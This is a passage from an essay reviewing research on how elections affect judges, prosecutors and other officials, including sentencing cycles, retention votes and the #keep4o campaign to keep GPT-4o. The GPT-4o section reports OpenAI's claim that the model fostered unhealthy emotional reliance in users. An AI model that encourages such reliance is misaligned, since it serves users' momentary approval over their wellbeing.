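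The early studies may have made cycles look more common than they are. Dippel and Poyker suggest in their 2020 version that some states may have computerised their sentencing records sooner because voters had heard stories about judges and elections and asked for the records. If so, researchers started with the states where cycles were most likely. Studies that found no cycles may also have gone unpublished.

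Boston and Silveira, in *The Electoral Connection in Court* (2023), studied how judges responded when the voters in their districts changed. Judges whose districts had become more conservative did not change their sentencing, and voters re-elected them less often. So a judge who worries that looking too lenient will hurt her chances of re-election may be right.

### The campaign to remove Judge Persky

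In 2016 Aaron Persky, a judge in Santa Clara County, California, sentenced the Stanford athlete Brock Turner to six months in jail for sexual assault. Persky was a few days from an uncontested re-election, so voters could not vote him out in the regular election. Opponents of the sentence instead campaigned for a recall, a special vote to remove an official before his term ends. In 2018 Persky became the first California judge to be recalled since 1932.

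Gordon and Yntiso, in *A Silent Corrupting Force?* (2020), studied how the campaign to recall Persky affected other judges. They used more than 22,000 sentences from six California counties, over 12,000 of which they matched to arrest records. Sentences became sharply more severe when the campaigners announced the recall. Severity did not jump similarly when voters removed Persky, perhaps because judges had already taken the risk of recall into account. The published version, *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022), also reports a large increase in severity associated with the campaign.

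An article in The Emancipator (2023) puts the increase at more than 30 per cent in the six weeks after the announcement, and the total at 88 to 403 extra years in prison across the six counties. Its author, a former Santa Clara County judge, had campaigned against the recall.

The change happened so quickly that crime or new judges taking office are unlikely to explain it. Judges most likely became harsher because they feared losing their seats, but that may not be the only reason. The public anger over Turner's sentence could also have convinced some judges that they had been too lenient, in which case they were changing their minds about what was right rather than pandering to voters.

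### Prosecutors and supreme court justices

Judges can only sentence the people whom prosecutors bring to court. In 2018, 2,344 local prosecutors' offices pursued 17 million criminal cases, according to Yntiso's *Partisan Prosecutions*. Most defendants plead guilty after a bargain with the prosecution, so the district attorney, who is the chief local prosecutor, matters at least as much as the judge in deciding who goes to prison. Voters elect district attorneys in all but a few states.

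In *Prosecutor Politics*, Okafor (2021) compiled the career histories of more than 4,200 district attorneys who served between about 1986 and 2006. He compared prison admissions in election years with those in other years, in 39 states where district attorneys serve four-year terms. Because counties vote in different years, he could separate the effect of an election from national trends in crime and punishment.

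Okafor found that counties sent more people to prison in years when the district attorney's office was on the ballot. The difference was as large as that between a typical district attorney and one harsher than 80 per cent of colleagues in the same state. Total months of imprisonment rose too, but by less, and only the difference from the following year was statistically clear. Arrests and crime rates did not rise in the same way, so changes in policing or crime are unlikely to be the cause. The pattern largely remained when Okafor excluded years in which sheriffs or mayors were also running.

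The effect was larger when the district attorney had an opponent, in Republican counties, and in the South. It shrank over the two decades, as did the share of Americans who thought the courts too lenient. District attorneys seem to have been responding to voters. Whether they were pandering depends on what those voters would have wanted if they had known the details of the cases.

Okafor also describes work by Bandyopadhyay and McCannon on prosecutors in North Carolina. Prosecutors who wanted re-election took 10 per cent more of their cases to trial, and having a challenger added another 15 per cent. A trial gives a prosecutor publicity that a plea bargain does not.

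If prosecutors become tougher before their own elections, studies of judges could wrongly attribute some of that effect to the judges. Dippel and Poyker checked for this by comparing judges within the same county and year, who would have dealt with the same district attorney. The election cycles they had found in judges' decisions were stronger in this comparison.

When state supreme court justices review a death sentence, they all vote on the same case, so voters can spot a dissenter more easily than they can spot a lenient trial judge, since each trial judge hears different cases. In a 1992 article that Huber and Gordon summarise, the political scientist Melinda Hall found that liberal justices were less likely to dissent from decisions upholding a death sentence if they served in states with short terms. In 1995 she reported that justices were more likely to uphold death sentences in the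 last two years of their terms. Brace and Hall (1997) found that Democratic justices upheld more death sentences in states with short terms.

Citizens of the states that Hall studied in 1995 overwhelmingly supported the death penalty, so these justices were moving towards public opinion. The 1995 result is the most comparable to the studies of trial judges because it concerns timing within a term, whereas states with short terms may differ from other states in many ways that affect how their justices vote. A missing dissent makes no difference to the prisoner if the majority would have upheld his sentence anyway, but it deprives later courts and the public of the argument against the decision.

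### Which sentence was right?

Suppose a Washington judge sentences a robber to 64 months just after an election, then sentences another robber with the same record to 71 months for the same crime just before the next election. The election probably changed the second man's sentence, but we can't tell from the difference whether 64 months was too short or 71 too long.

A judge who raises a sentence from 64 months to 71 as an election approaches is doing her job worse if 64 months is right, and better if 71 is. If 71 is right, abolishing elections might lead her to give everybody 64 months, and her sentences would then be consistent but always too short. Berdejó and Yuchtman say they cannot tell whether the public would be better off if judges were appointed.

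Public opinion cannot easily settle the matter. Most Americans have said in surveys that their courts are too lenient, but Roberts and Edwards's newspaper experiment suggests that fewer would say so if they knew the details of the cases.

Whichever sentence is right, the judge has treated the two robbers unequally. Berdejó and Yuchtman call this a major violation of horizontal equity, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

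A city that uses an AI system to decide benefit claims could check it for both inconsistency and error. It could run the same test claims on the versions in use two years and one month before a vote, and see whether the later version approved more weak claims.

Park (2017), in *The Impact of Judicial Elections in the Sentencing of Black Crime*, found that the proportion of Black felons sent to prison in Kansas rose by 2.4 percentage points in the last six months of the electoral cycle, while the proportion of white felons did not rise. This difference shows a fault in judges' decisions even though nobody can say what the correct sentences were.

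The correct punishment depends on the crime and the offender's record, not on race. If Kansas judges had been too lenient in ordinary years and elections corrected this, imprisonment rates should have risen for white felons as well. If the judges had already been sentencing correctly, rates should not have risen for anyone. An increase for one race alone is therefore hard to defend as a move towards better sentencing.

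The defence could still hold if judges had been giving Black defendants unusually light sentences in ordinary years, and the election brought those sentences into line with white defendants'. Park's abstract does not address that possibility, but evidence from Pennsylvania suggests otherwise. Huber and Gordon found that nonwhite defendants there received sentences 13 days to almost three months longer than white defendants in comparable cases, depending on the calculation.

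Gordon and Yntiso say the California recall may also have burdened minority defendants disproportionately, but indirectly. A general rise in sentences most affects the groups that appear in court most often, even if judges treat every defendant alike. That cannot explain the Kansas results, where sentences for white felons did not increase.

Other states do not repeat the Kansas pattern. An earlier version of *Electoral sentencing cycles* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger cycle for white defendants in North Carolina, according to Dippel and Poyker. Unequal treatment of white defendants would be just as hard to justify. Dippel and Poyker compared defendants by race in nine states and found no statistically significant gap in any of them. In Pennsylvania, for example, they estimated an increase of about 25 months for minority defendants and 6 months for others, but that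 difference was not significant.

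## What decides a vote on whether to keep the incumbent?

Voters nearly always keep a judge who faces a retention election. Between 1964 and 2025, they removed only 12 state supreme court justices this way. Where the reasons are well documented, opponents campaigned on unpopular rulings rather than slow or careless work.

A judicial retention vote gives voters nobody to compare the incumbent with. Someone who votes "no" doesn't know who will replace the judge, and the governor usually chooses the successor. After Iowans removed three justices in 2010, Governor Terry Branstad appointed all three replacements. He had also appointed one of the removed justices, Marsha Ternus, according to Ballotpedia's *Retention elections and judicial partisanship*.

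Reformers wanted retention votes for judges to attract little attention. *Alaska's Judicial Retention Elections* recounts that they proposed these votes in the early twentieth century to limit the influence of party politics on the courts while keeping judges somewhat accountable. A judge has no opponent to publicise her faults, so most people hear nothing about her. They tend to vote "yes" because they have no reason to remove her, or they leave the question blank. In most states a judge needs a simple majority of the votes cast, so people who skip the question leave the decision to others.

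### Sixty years of results

The political scientists Larry Aspin and William Hall studied 3,912 retention elections for trial and appellate judges in ten states between 1964 and 1994. *Judicial Retention Elections*, by Dann and Hansen, summarises the results. Voters removed 50 judges, or 1.3 per cent. Illinois accounted for 28 of the 50 because judges there need 60 per cent of the vote to stay. All but one of those 28 won at least half the vote. Under a simple majority rule in every state, only about one judge in 170 would have lost.

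The average "yes" vote to keep a judge fell from almost 85 per cent in 1964 to 69 per cent in 1992. On average, more than a third of those who turned out did not vote on the judges, and this was more common in places with larger populations.

Aspin counted ten defeats of state supreme court justices in retention elections between 1964 and 2014, according to LSE's *In many states simple elections to keep or fire judges* (2019). Since then, one justice has lost in Illinois and one in Oklahoma. Ballotpedia's *Only nine state supreme court justices have lost retention elections since 1990* reports that the average justice has won 71 per cent of the vote since 1990.

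Much of the variation in retention votes has little to do with individual judges. Ballotpedia's *State supreme court retention election results, 1990-present* gives average "yes" votes of 62 per cent in Alaska and 85 per cent in Maryland. Five Florida justices on the same ballot in 2022 finished within two points of one another. Three Colorado justices faced voters in both 2000 and 2010, and support for each fell by about 12 points. Voters were probably reacting to the court as a whole or to the political mood of 2010, since all three justices are unlikely to have become worse at their jobs by the same amount.

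A retention rate of 98 or 99 per cent also leaves out judges who quit before the vote. In Utah, judges who receive a negative review from the state's evaluation commission usually retire first, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Only one Utah judge on this year’s ballot received a negative review* (2026). Trent Nelson, a local judge in Weber County, was the first in a decade to try to keep his job after such a review. *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman* (Gehrke, 2026) reported that he was the only one of 57 judges behind in the early returns, by 54 per cent to 46. This is only one case, but it suggests that voters can punish poor work when somebody tells them about it.

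Other judges may survive because they give voters what they want, as the longer sentences before Pennsylvania's retention votes suggest.

### The justices who lost

California introduced retention elections in 1934, but its voters did not remove a supreme court justice until 1986, when they removed Chief Justice Rose Bird, Cruz Reynoso and Joseph Grodin. Bird had voted to reverse all 61 death penalty cases that came before her, and the other two had agreed with her in nearly all of theirs. Governor George Deukmejian and a group of district attorneys led the campaign against her. The two sides spent more than $11 million, Dann and Hansen report, and 66 per cent voted against Bird. After 61 cases, voters who supported the death penalty had good reason to think that she did not share their values, but it is less clear how many would have disagreed with her if they had read the cases.

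Penny White had only a short record on Tennessee's supreme court when she lost her seat in 1996. Her opponents focused on one case, in which she had agreed with a decision to overturn a death sentence. White received 45 per cent of the vote, while three appeal court judges on the same ballot received 65 or 66 per cent.

The campaign against White appears to have both turned some voters against her and brought in people who would otherwise have left the question blank. She received roughly 45,000 fewer "yes" votes than the other judges, so some people who approved of them must have turned against her. She also received more than 140,000 additional "no" votes, and about 100,000 more people voted on her than on the others.

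Later that year, voters in one Nebraska district removed David Lanphier by about two to one. His opponents objected to decisions that overturned murder convictions and struck down term limits. Several colleagues had joined him in the majority each time, but he was the one on the ballot.

Iowa provides the clearest evidence that some judges can lose their jobs over a ruling while others keep theirs. In 2009 all seven justices of its supreme court ruled that the state's ban on same-sex marriage was unconstitutional. Three of them faced voters in 2010, and all three lost, with 45 or 46 per cent voting to keep them. One of the three, Ternus, received only 39,000 fewer "yes" votes than in 2002, but "no" votes rose from 154,000 to 542,000.

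The other four kept their seats. David Wiggins survived with 55 per cent in 2012. In 2016 Mark Cady, who had written the opinion, won 65 per cent, and two colleagues who had joined it did about as well. The quality of the legal work cannot explain the different results, because all seven had signed the same opinion. By 2016 the US Supreme Court had legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, which left opponents with less to gain from removing a state judge.

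The law professor Todd Pettys studied why the defence of the Iowa justices failed in 2010. Its arguments neither changed angry voters' minds nor persuaded enough indifferent voters to turn the ballot over and vote "yes", according to the University of Iowa (2012). Pettys suggested that judges should discuss controversial rulings with the public, or that states should drop retention elections and appoint judges for a single, fairly short term.

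Thomas Kilbride lost his Illinois seat in 2020 even though 56.5 per cent of voters wanted to keep him. He would have stayed in office under a simple majority rule. His support had fallen by nine points since 2010, but vote totals alone cannot show why.

In 2024 Yvonne Kauger became the first Oklahoma Supreme Court justice to lose a retention vote, with 49.8 per cent. Two colleagues on the same ballot, Noma Gurich and James Edmondson, survived with 50.3 and 51.0 per cent. Three judges from the state's criminal appeals court got between 59 and 64 per cent, so something had hurt the supreme court justices as a group. Kauger had been more popular than Gurich and Edmondson in 2018. The tiny gap between her result and theirs in 2024 is poor evidence that voters thought her work was worse.

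### Campaigns that failed

Opponents have often failed to remove a justice, and sometimes they have barely reduced her share of the vote. The table compares several justices' results with those of others on the same ballot, their own earlier results, or past results in their state.

| Justice | "Yes" vote | Comparison | Gap (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Tennessee, 1996 | 45% | 65–66% for three appeal court judges on the same ballot | −20 | Removed |
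| George and Chin, California, 1998 | 75% and 69% | 76% and 71% for two other justices on the same ballot | −1 | Kept |
| Ternus, Iowa, 2010 | 45% | 76% for Ternus in 2002 | −31 | Removed |
| Wiggins, Iowa, 2012 | 55% | 74–75% for three newly appointed justices on the same ballot | −20 | Kept |
| Kilbride, Illinois, 2020 | 57% | 66% for Kilbride in 2010 | −9 | Removed (60% needed) |
| Bolick, Arizona, 2024 | 58% | 70% for Bolick in 2018 | −12 | Kept |
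| Kauger, Oklahoma, 2024 | 50% | 62% for Kauger in 2018 | −12 | Removed |
| Donohue, Dougherty and Wecht, Pennsylvania, 2025 | 64–66% | 68% and 71% for two justices in 2017 | −5 | Kept |
| Pohlman, Utah, 2026 | 76% | 81% average for Utah justices since 1990 | −5 | Kept |

Clint Bolick lost as much support in Arizona as Kauger did in Oklahoma, but he started with more and kept his seat. He and Kathryn Hackett King had voted to allow enforcement of a near-total abortion ban from 1864. Riley (2024) reported in *Judicial retention becomes political in 2024* that yard signs urged voters to remove both. Supporters of abortion rights can thus use the same tactic as opponents of same-sex marriage.

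Anti-abortion groups targeted Ronald George and Ming Chin in California in 1998, after the two justices voted to strike down a law requiring parental consent for minors' abortions. Dann and Hansen note that this campaign was less organised than the one against Bird and had no political party behind it. Both justices raised large sums to defend themselves.

A party's campaign to remove a judge does not always succeed. In November 2025 Republicans urged Pennsylvanians to remove three Democratic justices, and all three won easily. In Utah a year later, the Republican Party spent months campaigning against Justice Jill Pohlman. Her court had upheld a block on a near-total abortion ban, and its ruling on electoral districts had cost the party a seat in Congress. Yet Schott (2026) reports in *The Utah GOP told voters to fire Justice Jill Pohlman* that 71 per cent of people who voted for a Republican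 congressional candidate and answered the question on Pohlman voted to keep her. Among Democratic voters the figure was 83 per cent. About 240,000 more Republicans would have had to vote "no" to remove her.

Voters may have disliked the districting ruling less than party leaders did. Gehrke explains that the court had stopped the legislature from repealing a ban on gerrymandering that voters had passed. Pohlman's opponents also had other ways to change the court. Earlier in 2026, Republicans had expanded it from five justices to seven.

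*Polarization and partisanship in state supreme court elections* finds that party loyalty increasingly affects judicial elections, including formats that reformers designed to avoid it. Democrats did well in November 2026, which may have helped justices whom Republicans disliked. Such justices also kept their seats in Kansas, Missouri and Oklahoma, according to Burness (2026) in *How the Blue Wave Powered Liberal Judges in Supreme Court Elections*.

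Money helps opponents tell voters about a ruling, but the amounts spent do not predict the result well. Lanphier's opponents spent an estimated $200,000, or about $2 for every person who voted on him. In Oklahoma in 2024, the two sides together spent more than $3 million, again about $2 per voter, according to *Who's on your Oklahoma ballot* (GenXpletives, 2026), an anonymous newsletter. *The New Politics of Judicial Elections 2009–10* (Brennan Center, 2011) documents a national jump in spending on retention elections in 2010, the year of the Iowa defeats. Donors are likely to spend most where a ruling is already unpopular, so the effects of spending and unpopularity are hard to separate.

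### The movement to keep GPT-4o

No electorate has held a retention vote on an AI model, but many ChatGPT users have campaigned to keep one. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings, launched in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

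On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, and did so on 13 February. The protest on X was larger this time, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

A judge keeps her seat unless enough voters object, whereas GPT-4o's users had to object to keep the model, and the company made the decision. Unlike people voting on a judge, the users could also try the replacement. One who complained about GPT-5's personality wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

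That post comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), which studied 1,482 English-language posts made by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and the end of March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the posts, and found that 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

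Attachment was the most common reason in both studies. Lai found it in about 27 per cent of all posts, including some that described the model as a friend and mourned its loss. In Wu's study, 37 per cent of the posts that gave a reason cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship.

Usefulness came up less often. About 13 per cent of Lai's posts described GPT-4o as part of the user's work or complained that its removal had disrupted that work. Nearly half of these also expressed attachment, so the two motives are hard to pull apart. Wu found that 11 per cent of posts with a reason mentioned personal help with work, study or daily life, or a shared history of working together. That probably understates how many people thought GPT-4o did the job better. Another 31 per cent praised its style or the quality of its answers, a category that combines pleasant manners with good work,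 and 28 per cent said that no replacement was as good. (A post could count towards two categories.)

The demand for a choice is different from either of these, because someone can want the right to choose a model without thinking that model is the best. In Wu's study, 29 per cent of posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or fair treatment, and a third of those gave no other reason. Lai found language about rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15 per cent of other posts, but the posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that removing the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The evidence is weak because both measures rely on word lists, and people who complain about losing a choice are likely to talk about their rights anyway.

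OpenAI met the demand for choice by offering both models for six months, without deciding which was better. That option is not available when two judges compete for one seat on a court.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is harder to interpret. Some wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression, but OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If the company was right, some of GPT-4o's popularity came from a quality that was bad for the people who liked it. Posts on X cannot settle this because they do not show how users fared with either model.

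The #keep4o posts also can't show what most users wanted. People who preferred GPT-5, or did not notice the change, had little reason to post. The accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average, so the number of posts is a poor measure of the number of supporters. Lai warns that people may exaggerate their grief or anger for a public audience, and her sample includes some automated accounts. In Utah, Pohlman's opponents were also highly visible, but the vote counted everyone who answered the question, and only 24 per cent agreed with them.

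## Do appointed officials perform better than elected ones?

Appointed officials have done better than elected ones at managing city debt and running elections. Elected regulators have kept household electricity prices lower. In schools, whether officials are appointed or elected seems to make little difference.

A simple comparison between places that elect an official and places that appoint one can mislead, because those places also differ in other ways. Between 1995 and 2006, Californian cities with elected treasurers paid 15 per cent more to borrow money than cities with appointed ones, according to *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (2010), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. But the cities with elected treasurers also had more debt, and their residents had lower incomes and less education, so lenders might have charged them more even if their treasurers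 had been appointed.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but others may remain. One solution, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is to study referendums that either side could easily have won. Suppose two cities vote on whether to stop electing their treasurers, and the proposal gets 51 per cent in the first and 49 per cent in the second. The two electorates think almost alike, but only the first city now appoints its treasurer. If many pairs like this later differ in their borrowing costs, the method of choosing the treasurer is the likely reason.

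Where there are no close votes, researchers may look for an instrumental variable, which is something that pushed places towards one method but could not have affected results in any other way. Suppose a state once drew lots to decide which counties would appoint their school superintendents, and later let counties switch. Today 75 per cent of the counties that drew "appoint" use appointment, compared with 25 per cent of the others, and their test scores are 2 points higher on average. The draw changed the method in only half of the counties, so the estimated effect of appointment is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 points. Real instruments are rarely random like this one, so it is harder to rule out other ways they could have affected results.

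Researchers can also measure how officials' performance changes when a place switches its method of choosing them, and compare that with the change over the same years in places that don't switch. This removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a county's location. The comparison can still mislead if the place was changing in other ways at the same time.

### Treasurers, superintendents and election officials

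Whalley (2013), in *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, compared borrowing costs under elected and appointed city treasurers in California. Of the 203 cities in his sample, 31 voted on replacing an elected treasurer with an appointed one, and ten approved the change. After adjusting for debt, income and other measured differences, he found that cities with appointed treasurers paid 13 per cent less to borrow. His comparison of cities where the referendum was close put the saving at 23 per cent, though that figure depends on a small number of cities. Both methods favour appointment. Whalley estimates that Californian cities would save more than $20 million a year in total if they all appointed their treasurers.

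Nearly all of the saving came from refinancing, which is replacing an old loan with a cheaper one. Elected and appointed treasurers paid about the same on new debt. Refinancing takes expertise, and NBER notes that appointed treasurers often had more education, such as a master's degree in business or public policy. Voters are also unlikely to notice when a treasurer misses a chance to refinance, because the city keeps paying the old rate.

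*Elected Versus Appointed School District Officials* (Hoover, 2008), by contrast, found no difference in student performance between districts that appoint their superintendent or school board and districts that elect them. Research that followed Florida's 67 school districts over time and used instrumental variables also found no consistent difference. This may be because superintendents have less control over test scores, which also depend on teachers and families, than treasurers have over a city's loans.

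*To Elect or Appoint?* (Ferrer 2025) compares elected and appointed local election officials, using changes in how 1,116 counties in 13 states chose them over 62 years. Appointed officials raised turnout by 1 to 2 percentage points, or 500 to 1,000 more voters in a county with 50,000 eligible voters. Registration rates rose as well. Appointed officials also seem to have secured more resources, communicated more with voters and shortened the wait to vote.

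Ferrer attributes the difference to both selection and incentives. Appointed officials were better educated and had closer supervision. A county board that can dismiss an official may watch her more carefully than thousands of voters who hardly know the job exists, even though elections are supposed to make officials answer for their work.

Party bias doesn't seem to explain why elected officials perform worse. *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2024) uses data from nearly 5,900 races for the clerks who run local elections to compare counties that narrowly chose a Democrat with those that narrowly chose a Republican. Turnout, policies and election results were similar under both.

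Elected clerks may have a different advantage. *Elections and Representation in American Municipal Administration*, based on a 2023 survey of municipal clerks in five New England states, reports that elected clerks were more responsive to residents and more oriented towards public service than appointed ones. The survey compares different towns at a single time, so differences between the towns could explain the gap. This finding and the earlier one could also both be true, since a clerk can be helpful to residents and still run an office with long queues on election day.

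### State supreme courts

When a state supreme court decides a case, one of the justices usually writes an opinion explaining the decision, and later judges cite the opinions they find useful. Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, therefore measured the quality of justices' work by how often later opinions cited theirs favourably. They used about 405,000 signed majority opinions from 1947 to 1994.

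Citations show how useful an opinion is to other judges, not whether the decision was just. But they are somewhat related to competence. Among the few justices Ash and MacLeod could check, those with more citations also tended to have better ratings from lawyers' associations.

Several states changed how they chose justices during this period, and justices chosen under the old method continued to serve beside newcomers chosen under the new one. Both groups served on the same courts in the same years, under the same rules for keeping their seats, so a difference in their performance suggests that the selection method affected the quality of the justices chosen. Ash and MacLeod ranked the justices on each court by citations per opinion and adjusted for long-term trends in the quality of new justices. The table shows their estimates as places in the ranking of a nine-member court, with 95 per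 cent margins of error.

| Change in how the state chose justices | States | Change in rank (places) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan election to merit selection | 7 | +0.8 | ±0.6 |
| Partisan election to nonpartisan election | 3 | +0.8 | ±0.8 |
| Nonpartisan election to merit selection | 5 | −0.7 | ±2.4 |

Justices chosen in partisan elections received 6 to 8 per cent fewer citations per opinion than those chosen by merit selection or in nonpartisan elections. The advantage of merit selection over partisan elections also appeared in states where courts assign cases at random or in rotation. The advantage of nonpartisan elections is less certain, partly because their winners wrote opinions in more important cases, which attract more citations anyway.

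Ash and MacLeod found no gain when a state replaced nonpartisan elections with merit selection, but their estimate is compatible with merit selection raising a justice's rank by nearly two places or lowering it by three. They suggest that removing party bias may matter more than giving the choice to experts. If so, a public vote could still produce competent officials, but the estimate is too imprecise to support this.

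About 14 per cent of the justices chosen by merit commissions had previously worked in politics, compared with 31 per cent of those chosen in partisan elections. They were also more likely to have already been judges and to have attended a leading law school. These differences explain only part of the gap in citations. Ash and MacLeod also cite research by Norris that measured the quality of Canadian asylum judges by how often higher courts overturned their decisions. After a reform made appointments less partisan, the new judges had fewer decisions overturned.

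An upcoming election has a clearer effect on how much justices write than on how well they write. In a 2019 version of the research, *Selection and Incentive Effects of Elections*, Ash and MacLeod compared each justice with herself in other years and with her colleagues in the same year. Justices facing an election in which they could have an opponent decided fewer cases and wrote about a tenth of a standard deviation fewer words, probably because campaigning takes time. Retention elections had no such effect.

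Citations per opinion also fell before contested elections, but by too little to rule out chance. *The Performance of Elected Officials* (2016), the original version of the research, reported that election-year politics reduced judicial performance in both partisan and nonpartisan systems. The 2019 results support that claim for the amount of work judges did, but only weakly for its quality.

Choi, Gulati and Posner (2010), in *Professionals or Politicians*, give a more favourable account of elected justices. They examined justices' work from 1998 to 2000 and found that appointed justices wrote better opinions, as measured by citations, but that elected justices wrote enough additional opinions to make up for the difference in quality. They suggest that elected justices behave like politicians, who want to serve as many local people as possible, and appointed ones like professionals, who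 want the respect of other lawyers.

*Professionals or Politicians* also found that elected justices were no less independent than appointed ones. The 2007 version measured independence by how often a justice wrote an opinion opposing one by a colleague from the same party.

The number of opinions a justice writes is a doubtful measure of service to the public, because it includes dissents and separate concurring opinions, which don't settle disputes. Choi and colleagues also compared different states, so the extra opinions may reflect heavier caseloads or different court customs. Ash and MacLeod compared justices on the same court and found that those chosen by merit selection wrote about as much as their elected colleagues. This makes it unlikely that elections attract more productive people, though having to face voters could still make everyone on an elected court write more.

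Appointed justices may also have to please whoever decides whether they keep their jobs. Gordon describes research on appeals against death sentences in which justices followed public opinion more closely where they faced partisan elections or where a governor or legislature decided whether to reappoint them. The research found no such relationship in states with nonpartisan elections or in states that combine merit selection with retention votes. Because governors need votes, justices who depend on a governor's support may be almost as sensitive to voters as justices who need votes themselves.

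### Electricity prices and corrupt mayors

Most American states let the governor or the legislature appoint the commissioners who regulate electricity prices, but some elect them. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) reports research by Besley and Stephen Coate on 40 states that kept the same method from 1960 to 1997. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 less a year for electricity, at 1992 prices. When producers' costs changed, elected regulators also passed less of the change on to customers.

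Besley and Coate attribute this to the number of issues each vote covers. People choosing a governor have one vote for taxes, schools, crime and everything else, and few will base it on electricity prices. Electricity companies care a great deal about those prices, so a party can gain more by promising them a friendly regulator than it loses among voters. When the regulator is elected separately, prices are the main issue, and parties do best with a candidate who favours consumers. Albanians who dislike Diella are in the same position as voters in states with appointed regulators.

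Since none of the 40 states changed its method, something else about the states that elect regulators could account for their lower prices. Besley and Coate adjusted for production costs and for economic and demographic differences. Later research on 49 states added an instrumental variable and also found lower prices under elected regulators.

Low electricity prices have a drawback that voters may not see until later. States with elected regulators had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, which suggests that companies there invested less in their networks. Once a company has built power lines, it can't move them, so a regulator can please voters by holding prices down. Companies that expect this have less reason to build. Besley treats the evidence on power cuts as suggestive and says the drawbacks of electing regulators are harder to measure than the benefits.

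Elections also seem to reduce corruption. Brazil's mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so only those in their first have to think about re-election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities picked by public lottery. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) used the reports on 496 of them. Under second-term mayors, 7.4 per cent of the audited federal money was linked to fraud, diversion of funds or inflated prices. The share was 27 per cent lower under first-term mayors.

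Ferraz and Finan conclude that neither extra time to learn how to steal nor electoral skills that also help people steal explains why second-term mayors are more corrupt. They looked at municipalities where the sitting mayor had narrowly won or lost in 2000, and at first-term mayors with earlier political experience. Because all of the mayors had won an election, the comparison shows how the prospect of another election affects mayors, but not how an appointed mayor would behave.

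The difference reached 9 percentage points in municipalities without local media, but was small in those with local media or a public prosecutor. Journalists and prosecutors may restrain a mayor even in his last term, so elections make less difference there. Voters respond to evidence of corruption when they get it. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found that releasing the audits before an election cut sitting mayors' chances of winning by about 20 per cent, and by more in places with a radio station.

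### What separates these jobs

The last column of this table is a rough judgement, but the others summarise the evidence.

| Job | Measure | Who did better | What voters can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| City treasurer | Borrowing costs | Appointed | Very little |
| School superintendent | Student performance | No consistent difference | Test scores, which many people affect |
| Local election official | Turnout, waiting times | Appointed | Queues on election day |
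| Supreme court justice | Citations per opinion | Merit selection over partisan election | A few famous rulings |
| Electricity regulator | Household prices | Elected | Every bill |
| Electricity regulator | Power cuts | Appointed | Power cuts, perhaps years after the decision |
| Brazilian mayor | Misuse of federal money | Mayors who could run again | Poor services, and audits if published |

Elected regulators do better than appointed ones on some measures and worse on others. They do better on the measure that voters see every month, but visibility can't fully explain this, because voters can also see test scores and queues.

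The answer also depends on whether the job mainly requires skill or taking the right side. Hardly anyone in a city wants to pay more interest than necessary, so the choice of treasurer depends only on who is good at the work. In Alesina and Tabellini's theory, this kind of task should go to appointed officials. But electricity customers and shareholders want opposite things, and an election gives the regulator a reason to side with the customers. Facing another election also gives a corrupt mayor, who already knows he shouldn't steal, a reason not to.

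This explanation fits the results reasonably well, but the results cover only six jobs, which researchers chose partly because records were available. It is also easier to find a pattern in known results than to predict new ones.

The city's AI system for housing benefit would do both kinds of work. Applying the law correctly to a claim is like refinancing a loan, because nearly everyone wants it done well but few can judge whether it was. Deciding whether to ask for missing documents before refusing a claim is closer to setting electricity prices, because claimants and taxpayers may disagree about how much effort the city should make.

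Writing a clear supreme court opinion takes skill, but what the opinion decides may depend on the justice's values. Gordon thinks the case against elections is strongest for trial courts, where much of the work is routine and there is a risk of bias against particular groups of defendants. He finds the case for elections most compelling for supreme courts, where the law is often unclear and a ruling can affect the whole state. A commission may choose able justices whose values differ from the public's, and critics complain that lawyers' associations often dominate these commissions.

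### The Kansas vote of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, a year after Mexico first elected judges nationwide, Kansans voted on whether to elect their supreme court justices. They rejected the proposed amendment to the state constitution by 378,629 votes to 239,017 (61 per cent to 39), according to the count Fierro (2026) reported the next day in *Kansas votes "NO" keeping current selection process of Supreme Court Justices*. Kansas therefore keeps merit selection, with a nominating commission of five lawyers and four non-lawyers. Justices face a retention vote after their first year and every six years after that.

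Supporters of the Kansas amendment told voters it would increase democracy. AP reported in *Kansas voters reject a proposal seeking to remake the state's top court* (2026) that supporters wanted to move the court to the right so it would overturn a 2019 ruling that the state constitution protects abortion rights. Conservatives had also objected for at least 20 years to rulings that forced the legislature to spend more on public schools.

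Supporters of abortion rights and public schools campaigned against the amendment. The Kansas Press Association opinion column *Diabolical judicial selection amendment swept away by a righteous tsunami* (2026) argued that the amendment would have turned justices into politicians and exposed the court to big money and ideological purity tests. The column also praised the existing system for protecting less fortunate people for 70 years.

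Kansas is one of the seven states in which Ash and MacLeod compared justices from partisan elections with those from merit selection. In the state's vote on whether to elect justices, both sides expected elections to change how the court ruled on abortion and school funding, and their disagreement was not about the quality of legal opinions. Some of the 378,629 people who voted against electing justices may have liked the appointed justices' decisions without objecting to judicial elections in general.

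## Do voters pick the more competent candidates?

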